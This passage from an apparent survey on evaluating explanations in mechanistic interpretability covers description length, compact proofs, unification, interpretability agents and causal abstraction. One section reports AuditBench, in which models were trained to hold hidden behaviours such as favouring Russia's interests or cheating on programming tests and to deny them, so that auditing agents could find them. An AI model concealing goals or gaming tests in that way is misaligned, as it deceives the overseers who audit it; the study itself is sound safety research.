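where $L_{\max}$ is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A curve with six parameters should therefore beat a straight line, which has two, only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 4.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it concerns predictive accuracy, not truth. When data are scarce, a simple hypothesis known to be false can predict better than a complicated true one whose parameters are hard to estimate. The argument also depends on counting parameters, and an English label has no obvious parameters to count.

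Probability gives another reason to prefer the less flexible of two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that an attention head picks out the first name in a sentence, and a rival is that it picks out a name by grammatical role, without specifying which of eight roles. If all eight roles were equally probable beforehand and the results fit only one, the results had a probability of at most 1/8 under the rival. If the first hypothesis made the results certain, they favor it by a factor of at least 8. This advantage decides between the two only if they started out about equally probable.

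Some philosophers say that simple hypotheses deserve higher priors. They argue that there are infinitely many possible hypotheses and the probabilities of incompatible ones cannot add up to more than 1, so very long ones must on the whole have tiny probabilities. That is correct, but the same is true of hypotheses far down the list in any other ordering, so the argument gives no reason to think that a particular ten-word label is more probable than a particular twelve-word one.

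### Paying for a hypothesis in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle puts simplicity and fit on the same scale. One imagines sending the data to somebody in two parts, first the hypothesis and then whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises the total

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H),\qquad L(D\mid H)=-\log_2 P(D\mid H)$$

Suppose hypothesis A takes 20 bits to state and leaves 100 bits of data unexplained, while hypothesis B takes 60 bits and leaves 50. B has the lower total, 110 bits against 120. With half as much data, the unexplained part is half as long for each hypothesis, so A has the lower total, 70 bits against 85.

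| Hypothesis | Cost of the hypothesis | Total with all the data | Total with half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| B | 60 bits | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 + 25 = 85 |

B gives the shorter total message with all the data, A gives the shorter one with half, and they tie at 80%. The sender transmits the hypothesis only once, but the unexplained data take more bits as the dataset grows. With ten times the data, the message would take 560 bits with B and 1,020 with A, so the extra 40 bits needed to state B would hardly matter. Akaike's penalty also matters less as data are added, because $k$ stays fixed while the log-likelihoods grow.

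MDL is closely related to Bayes' rule. A code that spends $n$ bits on a hypothesis corresponds to a prior of $2^{-n}$, so A starts out $2^{40}$ times as probable as B. The full data favour B by a factor of $2^{50}$, which leaves B ahead by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. MDL therefore offers no independent reason to believe simple hypotheses. The choice of code determines the priors, and in a language where B cost only 40 bits, B would also win with half the data, with a total of 65 bits to A's 70.

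Simplicity should matter most to an interpretability agent after a handful of experiments, and less with each further experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results. If they predict the same result for every possible experiment, no amount of data will outweigh a difference in their lengths, and the ranking will depend entirely on the language in which they are written.

### Networks that nobody designed to be simple

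A more specific objection to favouring simple explanations of a neural network is that training rewards the network for accurate outputs, not for having a short explanation in English. For example, the simple explanation that GPT-2 small removes the repeated name omits the model's backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described two algorithms for this, "pizza" and "clock". The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely was supposed to use pizza, but the pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula explained 98%. They found that the network does use pizza, and that weaker signals in the same neurons compensate on inputs where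 the algorithm works badly. Anyone who chose between the two simple accounts by fit alone would have wrongly picked clock.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that a network that does well on new data must have exploited regularities, which are what make compression possible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it never generalises. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" says that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They present this as a conjecture on which the field depends, and accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

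There is some evidence that training favours mechanisms with fewer neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Such a network can use either of two mathematical representations with the same number of dimensions, but a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and at least 100 for the second. Networks learn the first much more often. But a mechanism with few neurons may still take many words to describe, so simplicity measured on the network's parts is more likely to indicate that an explanation is true than the brevity of an English sentence is.

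### Description length instead of sparsity

Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with fewer active features per token, given the same quality of reconstruction. This is a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace it with description length and call the result an MDL-SAE. The sender transmits the feature activations for every token and, just once, the decoder that turns them back into approximate activations of the network. If $L_0$ of the SAE's $D$ features are active on a token, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

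$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

The $\log_2 D$ bits specify which feature is active. One SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per activation, it needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the network's 768 numbers directly. This comparison slightly favors the SAE because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance. It also leaves out the decoder, but if each of the decoder's 19.2 million numbers also takes 7 bits, the SAE uses fewer bits in total after about 34,000 tokens.

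A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would be as sparse as possible, with only one feature active at a time, but it would just be a lookup table. By the formula, its description length is about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the terms in the brackets instead of adding them; the SAE has a shorter description either way.) Minimising the number of active features leads towards such a table, whereas minimising description length stops well short of it.

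They tried this on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths that reconstructed the images equally well. The sparsest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, researchers have found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can split them into three features: one for the first property alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together.

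| How often both occur | Features | Average number active | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% (independent) | Three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | Three | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Sparsity always favours splitting. Description length favours it only when the combination is common enough to deserve a feature of its own.

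Short codes alone would not make features understandable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", meaning that one can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. The evidence for the method is still thin, since the experiment used digits and the argument about splitting relies on a toy model. Finding the best SAE also involves training many and comparing them. MDL-SAEs rank dictionaries of features, not the labels that an agent writes for those features, although an agent will do less redundant work if its dictionary doesn't contain dozens of versions of the letter "P".

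### Judging an explanation by its proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure simplicity and accuracy together by turning an explanation into a proof that the network is right on at least some percentage of its inputs. Running the network on every input proves the exact percentage, but takes very long. At the other extreme, no work at all is needed to prove that accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high percentage with little computation. The method has three steps:

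1. Use the explanation to write a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights.
2. Prove on paper that the program's bound is valid for any weights.
3. Run the program on the network, and record how many operations it takes and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

The program assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. A mistaken explanation therefore leads to a bound that is low but still valid.

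The length of the proof here means the time it takes to check, not the time spent finding it. This measure differs from the three above. For example, the instruction "try every input" is very short, but the resulting proof is enormous.

They tested the method on 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. According to their explanation, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

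| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Knowing how the network is built makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee falls to 70%. The true accuracy is 99.9%, and the gap comes from approximations in the explanation and conservative estimates in the proof. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

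Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation of the networks that combine rearrangements, to replace two earlier ones that contradicted each other, and used compact proofs to compare all three. The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and the check took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and Wu and colleagues found that many of these didn't work as they had thought. Neither of the earlier explanations produced a useful bound for any network.

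A low bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever translates the informal explanation into a program may do it too pessimistically. A high bound is much stronger evidence, and it is especially useful when an agent writes the explanation, because the bound is valid whatever the agent proposes. The agent can't raise it by rewording, as it can a detection score. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross mentioned this as a reason for wanting proofs.

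### Why the proofs don't scale

Gross told Filan that trying every input takes about a minute and a half for four numbers, but for 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Larger networks therefore need compact proofs most, but they also contain more small, unstructured effects. These usually cancel out, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that they add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate.

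MLP layers are hard to interpret even in tiny networks. Yip and colleagues showed that the MLP layer in their addition network approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every input. The bounds were 0.48 to 0.70, and any bound below 1 is informative, but the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build proofs automatically, instead of by hand, from a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several layers at once. So far the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove limits on how far an SAE can depart from GPT-2 when somebody replaces words with synonyms, but only one layer at a time, because current verification software can't handle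 the full model.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens rather than seeking worst-case guarantees. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a first step with a method that calculates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. The method works for random networks, which have not been trained and so have no learned mechanism to explain.

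### Hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2011 book that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without spoiling it. In one Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is with Hades. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict the same winters. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, but a different tilt would produce different seasons.

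Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula, which gives each explanation $E$ the score

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the likelihood of the data and $k(E)$ is a measure of complexity. They count an explanation as hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, meaning that no small edit, such as inserting or replacing a few symbols, gives a higher value.

If $k$ is description length and the logarithm is to base 2, $hv$ is the total of the two-part code with a minus sign, which gives −120 for hypothesis A and −110 for B. The only new element is the comparison with nearby explanations, and this does not help with ranking. The hypothesis with the shortest total code is always at a local maximum, but many worse ones may be too, and ranking them still requires comparing $hv$ itself. An agent that rewords a label until no small change improves its score will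 also reach a local maximum, provided that the score penalises length. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did much the same with its 45 rewordings, and this is unlikely to be what Deutsch had in mind.

The formula also fails to capture the example of the Demeter myth. Replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long changes neither accuracy nor complexity, so the myth can still be a local maximum. Requiring every edit to lower the score would exclude the myth, but it would also exclude the axis explanation, since replacing a word with a synonym needn't lower the score. The myth is a worse explanation than "it gets cold once a year" because it uses more words to predict the same winters, and an ordinary length penalty already accounts for that.

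Deutsch's idea is more useful as a check on a hypothesis than as a score. An agent can change one part of its hypothesis at a time and ask which of its results would count against the change. This check would have shown that HyVE's planned ablation in the circuit that counts "x" was a weak test, because changing the hypothesis about where the head attends does not change the predicted result.

A related complaint is that a hypothesis is ad hoc, like Uri Geller's explanation that he was having an off night. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An added hypothesis $H$ is ad hoc if it helps to explain the awkward data but neither the original explanation $E$ nor background knowledge $B$ supports it. They measure this by

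$$P(H)-P(H\mid E,B)$$

The formula is stricter than the wording. Its value is positive only if $E$ and $B$ make $H$ less probable, and it is zero for an addition to which they are irrelevant.

Schindler's test adds something to a simple word count. Researchers had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and this background knowledge made Claude's proposal that head 16.1 of Llama-3-8B was a backup more probable, even though it might look like an excuse for a failed prediction. A code based on background knowledge would give such a proposal a short description and an exception that nothing else supports a much longer one, whereas a word count would treat the two alike.

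## Scope, unification and practical use

A hypothesis can be short because it covers very little. "Head 9.9 copied 'Joseph' in one sentence" is brief and well supported, but nearly worthless. People who rank explanations therefore want a good one to do more than fit the evidence. They may want scope, which is how many cases the hypothesis covers; unification, which is whether it connects facts that would otherwise be unrelated; or practical use, which is what it lets somebody do.

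Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, treat scope and unification as one virtue, but an explanation can easily have one without the other. A catalogue that labels each of an SAE's 16,000 features has wide scope but doesn't unify them, because no label makes any other more likely to be right. The published account of the IOI circuit explains how 26 heads work together, but its scope is narrow because it covers only one kind of sentence.

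### How far a label applies

The label given to head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, claimed more than the evidence supported. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) described the head as a previous-token head. In an IOI sentence, such a head carries information about the first "John" to the next position, and later heads use this to recognise the second "John". Experiments by Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently show this pattern, so the researchers tested the head on ordinary text. There, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

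That is 63 of 150 texts. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 34% and 50%. This is low for a head named after the behaviour, but well above chance, since a head that picked a position at random in a 100-token passage would land on the previous token about 1% of the time. The rate for other heads in the same layer would be a fairer comparison.

The easiest fix is to narrow the label to IOI sentences, where the original evidence came from. The result on ordinary text doesn't count against the narrower label, but the agent's results cast some doubt on it, so it needs its own test at the position just after the first name.

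Splitting the label makes sense if the other 87 texts have something in common. For example, the head might attend to the previous token inside a name and to the start of the sentence elsewhere. A two-part label is useful only if it specifies when each behaviour occurs, because "attends to the previous token or to something else" fits any result. If nothing distinguishes the 63 texts from the 87, researchers should reject "previous-token head" as a general description. The 42% would still be a useful measurement, but it wouldn't explain anything. Researchers who narrow or split a label after seeing the exceptions also have to test the new version on fresh text.

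Research practice can encourage labels that are too broad. When Tigges and colleagues tracked heads through training, they counted a head as having a role if it scored above 10% on a test for that role and ablating it hurt performance. These criteria suit a search for heads that contribute to a task, but a head can meet them while doing something else most of the time. Haklay and colleagues instruct their agent to give a single "unified hypothesis" that covers the majority of prompts. No simple label can do that for a head with two roles, each on half of the inputs.

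### Fewer facts, or fewer patterns of argument

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science produces understanding by reducing the number of facts people have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, replaces separate laws about pressure and diffusion with the ordinary laws of mechanics. Such facts are hard to count, because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman tried to define which facts are independent, but Philip Kitcher showed that the definition failed. Kitcher argued in 1981 that a theory unifies by using a few patterns of argument repeatedly to derive many conclusions. The patterns have to be strict, since "God wanted it, so it happened" would otherwise explain everything.

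Both accounts describe something people value in a theory, but neither shows that a unified theory is more likely to be true. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that the five regular solids fit between the spheres of the six known planets. His idea was wrong, even though it explained both the number of planets and their distances from the Sun. Similarly, a neural network may perform two similar tasks with unrelated mechanisms, in which case an explanation that unifies them would be false.

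Wayne Myrvold gave a probabilistic answer in 2003. Unification supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes facts informative about each other. On Copernicus's theory, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which happens when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky. The position of the Sun therefore indicates when Mars will reverse, whereas Ptolemy's theory needed an extra assumption to link the two. For a hypothesis $H$ and facts $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives

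$$\log\frac{P(H\mid A,B)}{P(H)}=\log\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A)}+\log\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B)}+U$$

$$U=\log\frac{P(A,B\mid H)}{P(A\mid H)\,P(B\mid H)}-\log\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The first two terms on the right of the upper equation are the support from each fact alone. $U$ is the extra support from the link between the two facts, minus whatever link people already expected. The expected part is the same for every rival, so it never changes a ranking. Myrvold added in 2017 that merely giving two facts a common origin provides no further support.

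### One bit for a shared mechanism

The cognitive scientists Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, call the first part of $U$ co-explanation. For an explanation $E$ and any number of observations, it is

$$\log P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid E)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid E)$$

Suppose an agent finds that two attention heads are both active on a sentence, and two hypotheses each give each observation a probability of 0.5. On the first, a single earlier signal switches both heads on or off together, so the pair also has a probability of 0.5. On the second, the heads are independent, and the pair has a probability of 0.25. In bits:

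| Hypothesis | Sum for the separate observations | Log-likelihood of the pair | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Independent heads | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The shared account gains one bit from unification, which favours it by 2 to 1. But the likelihood already includes that bit, because the shared account's likelihood of 0.5 is twice its rival's 0.25. A judge who scores fit and unification separately and then adds the scores would count the bit twice and favour the shared account by 4 to 1. A prompt that asks a language model to rate "fit with the data" and "unifying power" on separate scales risks the same double counting.

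How much of the likelihood counts as co-explanation also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the agent records whether the first head was active and whether the second matched it. The shared account now gives these observations probabilities of 0.5 and 1, so its co-explanation is zero, while its log-likelihood is still −1. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point with doctors who record a patient's temperature minus blood oxygenation instead of the two readings.

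The usual scores for feature labels treat the test passages as independent, which makes co-explanation zero for every label. An agent can collect evidence of co-explanation only by recording several things at once and checking whether they vary together.

A unifying hypothesis is also riskier. Finding one head active and the other silent would have refuted the shared account. Twenty observations contain 190 pairs, so a hypothesis that links them all can fail in many more ways than one that predicts each separately. People don't always prefer the broader explanation. In one experiment, participants were asked why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They preferred a fear of staining a rug to obsessive–compulsive disorder, which would also predict many other behaviours that nobody had checked.

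The opposite error is to value the links too much. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists do this when they connect every odd fact through an elaborate web of hidden events. The links can be worth many bits, but the web may be so improbable to begin with that the theory still ranks below its rivals.

### The same heads in different circuits

Induction heads are the field's best example of unification. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and makes that token more likely. At the second "John" in an IOI sentence, the head signals that the name is a repeat. Another task asks GPT-2 small to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The second "17" directs an induction head to "32", and MLP layers then promote the numbers above it. One pattern of argument, in Kitcher's sense,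 covers a step in a grammar task and a step in a number task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Olsson and colleagues (2022) as evidence that models reuse these heads in many tasks.

The circuit descriptions that Haklay and colleagues collected contain more cases like this. Seven heads of GPT-2 small appear in two of three published circuits. The third circuit predicts the next letter of an acronym, such as "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE".

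| Head | Names (IOI) | Years | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 4.11 | Carry information to the next token | | Carry information to the next word |
| 5.5 and 6.9 | Induction | Find the starting year | |
| 5.8 | Induction | | Brings word information to the acronym |
| 8.11 | | Finds the starting year | Copies a capital letter |
| 9.9 | Copies a name | | Copies a capital letter |

Random sets of the same sizes (18, 8 and 8 of the model's 144 heads) would have only two or three overlaps. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because some heads may affect everything.

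The most useful case is head 9.9, which Haklay and colleagues' agent concluded finds human recipients. That label gives no reason to expect the head in a circuit for acronyms. Both roles make sense if 9.9 copies whatever it attends to and other heads direct its attention. Finding that it copies names would then make it more probable that it copies letters, which is what co-explanation measures. The agent started from IOI sentences and never saw the evidence from the acronym circuit. Before accepting a label for a head, an agent could check whether the head belongs to any other published circuit and whether the label would make sense there.

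An explanation can also unify findings across networks. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely, which puzzled the researchers who found them. Tigges and colleagues describe such heads as copy suppression heads, which lower the score of an earlier token that the network already strongly predicts. In GPT-2 small they suppress the right name, but in Pythia models they can help by suppressing the wrong one. "Copy suppression" therefore describes the heads in both networks, while "makes the right answer less likely" is accurate only for GPT-2 small.

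### What general laws would add

Tigges and colleagues followed several Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The algorithm was more stable than the heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the name mover and copy suppression heads together continued to account for more than 70% of the measured effect on the answer. A hypothesis about the algorithm therefore covers far more cases than one about head 4.6.

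In most of these Pythia models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. This pattern could be a law or just a true generalisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the difference with a law, "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", and a statement that is merely true, that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. The models share an architecture and training data, and each training step used 2.1 million tokens, so 2 billion tokens always corresponds to about 950 steps. Only models trained with other batch sizes could show whether the number of tokens or the number of steps matters.

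Tigges and colleagues mention the possible explanation that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. If so, a model trained on text with fewer repeated phrases should develop induction heads later. A law like this would give an agent grounded priors for a network nobody has examined. It would also be evidence against whole classes of hypotheses, including some nobody had proposed.

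Interpretability has few candidates for general patterns so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research as weak on both unification and laws, and compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved. An agent should still treat a general pattern as a prior rather than a finding. The larger Pythia models have duplicate token heads in their IOI circuits but Pythia-160M does not, so an agent that assumed this pattern would search Pythia-160M's circuit for heads it lacks.

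### Giving agents the tools

Barez and colleagues report in their survey that current mechanistic tools "do not provide clear gains to interpretability agents". This remark is based on *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), which tests prediction. The researchers first had an agent find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misreported the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

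Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. In the true claims the edit had changed it by at least 50 points, and in the false ones by at most 15. A second agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools:

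- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text
- an SAE with labelled features.

Each score below is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | SAE |
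|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Allowing more calls or studying a second model, Qwen3-8B, did not change these results.

The agents made some use of the tools. With Claude, each tool changed between 8% and 16% of the answers, mostly towards "no effect", which was right about as often as it was wrong. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The language autoencoder's output gave the causal link for three of the 479 true claims.

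Activation oracles also have problems, including hallucination and vagueness, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026). *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found them right on 17% to 65% of samples in a task about secret words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can learn to suppress information the network contains, so its failure to mention something is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

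Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activations but not change them, because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't cover activation patching or steering. It also concerns behaviour caused by the prompt, where a capable reader can already find most of the clues in the conversation.

Results from an actual audit were more mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These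 tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and slightly lowered success on models with stronger training against confessing. The agent did best, succeeding in 58% of runs, with a tool that needed no access to activations. This tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

The two studies seem to disagree about what agents find hard, but they set different tasks. Karvonen and colleagues took four causes that researchers had discovered with the language autoencoder, and asked older Claude models to guess them from a description of the behaviour alone. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, so Karvonen and colleagues think choosing between hypotheses is the harder problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent struggled to come up with the right hypothesis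 at all. The Claude models were told the behaviour and only had to explain it, while the auditing agent had to discover the behaviour itself. An agent asked to explain an attention head may face both problems.

### Useful and true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness, which they regard as a sign of truth, and sometimes it is. For example, the explanation that parameter names misled Gemma suggested a remedy that worked. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which counts against the rival idea that any renaming would have helped. These results are good evidence for the explanation because it predicted them and the rival did not. The likelihood already includes this evidence, so a bonus for usefulness would be another case of double counting.

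An explanation's usefulness does not always depend on whether it is true. Navigators still find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, although they are not. In *AuditBench*, an SAE correctly pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. For another hidden behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE's features and 1 of 16 without them.

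Unlike truth, usefulness also depends on the user. Descriptions from the same autoencoder left GPT-5.5's score about the same and made Gemini's much worse. A ranking should therefore report usefulness separately from the evidence for a hypothesis, and state the user, the task and that user's score without an explanation.

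## Evidence from causal interventions

An explanation can help someone predict what a network will do and still describe the wrong mechanism. To find the right mechanism, researchers usually intervene on the network by ablation, activation patching or similar methods. These experiments provide the best evidence about mechanisms and come closest to Woodward's standard of ruling out every explanation but one. But an intervention can be designed so loosely that a false explanation gets a nearly perfect score.

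### What would change if this were changed

Woodward set out the underlying account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't bring one on, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. Woodward says that explaining something means saying what it depends on, and he means this kind of dependence.

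According to Woodward, an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y must set the value of X regardless of X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with anything else that affects Y. Drug trials use placebos because patients might recover due to the attention they get rather than the drug. In a network, it is easy to affect Y by a route that bypasses X, because a researcher who overwrites an activation vector may change hundreds of numbers at once, and some of them may affect Y independently of X.

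The choice of contrast also matters. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. An experimenter could discover this by swapping the crimson target for a scarlet one, but not by swapping it for a blue one.

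Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for an activity or merely happens to be in the same system. Changing the part should change the activity, and changing the activity should change what the part does. The hippocampus passes because damaging it makes rats worse at navigating a maze, and navigating the maze changes which hippocampal cells fire. The heart fails because, although stopping it also prevents a rat from running the maze, it doesn't beat differently for left and right turns.

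Some philosophers objected that nobody can intervene on a whole activity without also changing its parts, so half of the test doesn't use interventions in Woodward's sense. Craver and colleagues later restated the idea to say that a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the activity's input and its output. This version suits networks well because a researcher can change the sentence and see how an attention head responds, then change the head's output and see how the answer responds. The last MLP layer that Khan and colleagues studied in Llama-3-8B fails the test because it responds to the sum but hardly affects the answer. The test can also wrongly exclude a backup such as head 16.1, because removing it affects the answer only when other heads have already been removed.

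### Two hypotheses with the same answers

Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small might work out the *position* of the name that occurs once (here the first of the two names) and then output whatever name is there. Or it might work out the *name* itself, "Mary", and pass that along. The two hypotheses predict the same answer to every sentence of this kind, so no number of ordinary sentences can distinguish them.

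Swapping activations between sentences can test whether they hold the intermediate result. Suppose a second sentence is "When Anne and Tom went to the park, Anne gave a ball to", where the answer is "Tom", the second name. A researcher runs the model on this sentence, copies the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate result, and inserts them while the model processes the sentence about Mary and John.

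| Hypothesis | What the swap transfers | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores the position | "second" | John |
| The network stores the name | "Tom" | Tom |
| It stores neither in this place | nothing relevant | Mary |

The swap distinguishes between the hypotheses because it puts the network in a state that no ordinary sentence produces. It works only if the hypotheses predict different intermediate results. For example, the network might look for the repeated name or for the grammatical subject. Under either hypothesis, it would store "John" for the first sentence and "Anne" for the second, so this swap wouldn't show which is right. A researcher would have to intervene earlier, on whatever detects the repetition, or write sentences in which the subject isn't the repeated name.

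### Causal abstraction, step by step

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that it covers many of the field's methods, including ablation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher does the following:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with an intermediate variable. In the example, the variable is the position of the unrepeated name, and the last step outputs the name in that position.
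2. Choose a place in the network and an alignment map, $\phi$. The map rewrites the activation vector there as a new list of equally many numbers, some of which stand for the variable. It has to be reversible, so that the researcher can turn the new list back into activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the rewritten list for the base, replace the numbers that stand for the variable with those from the source. Turn the list back into activations and let the network finish.
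4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, taking the variable's value from the source and everything else from the base.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If $N$ and $A$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap from source $s$ into base $b$, and $D$ is the set of pairs, then

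$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{s\to b}=A_{s\to b}\right]$$

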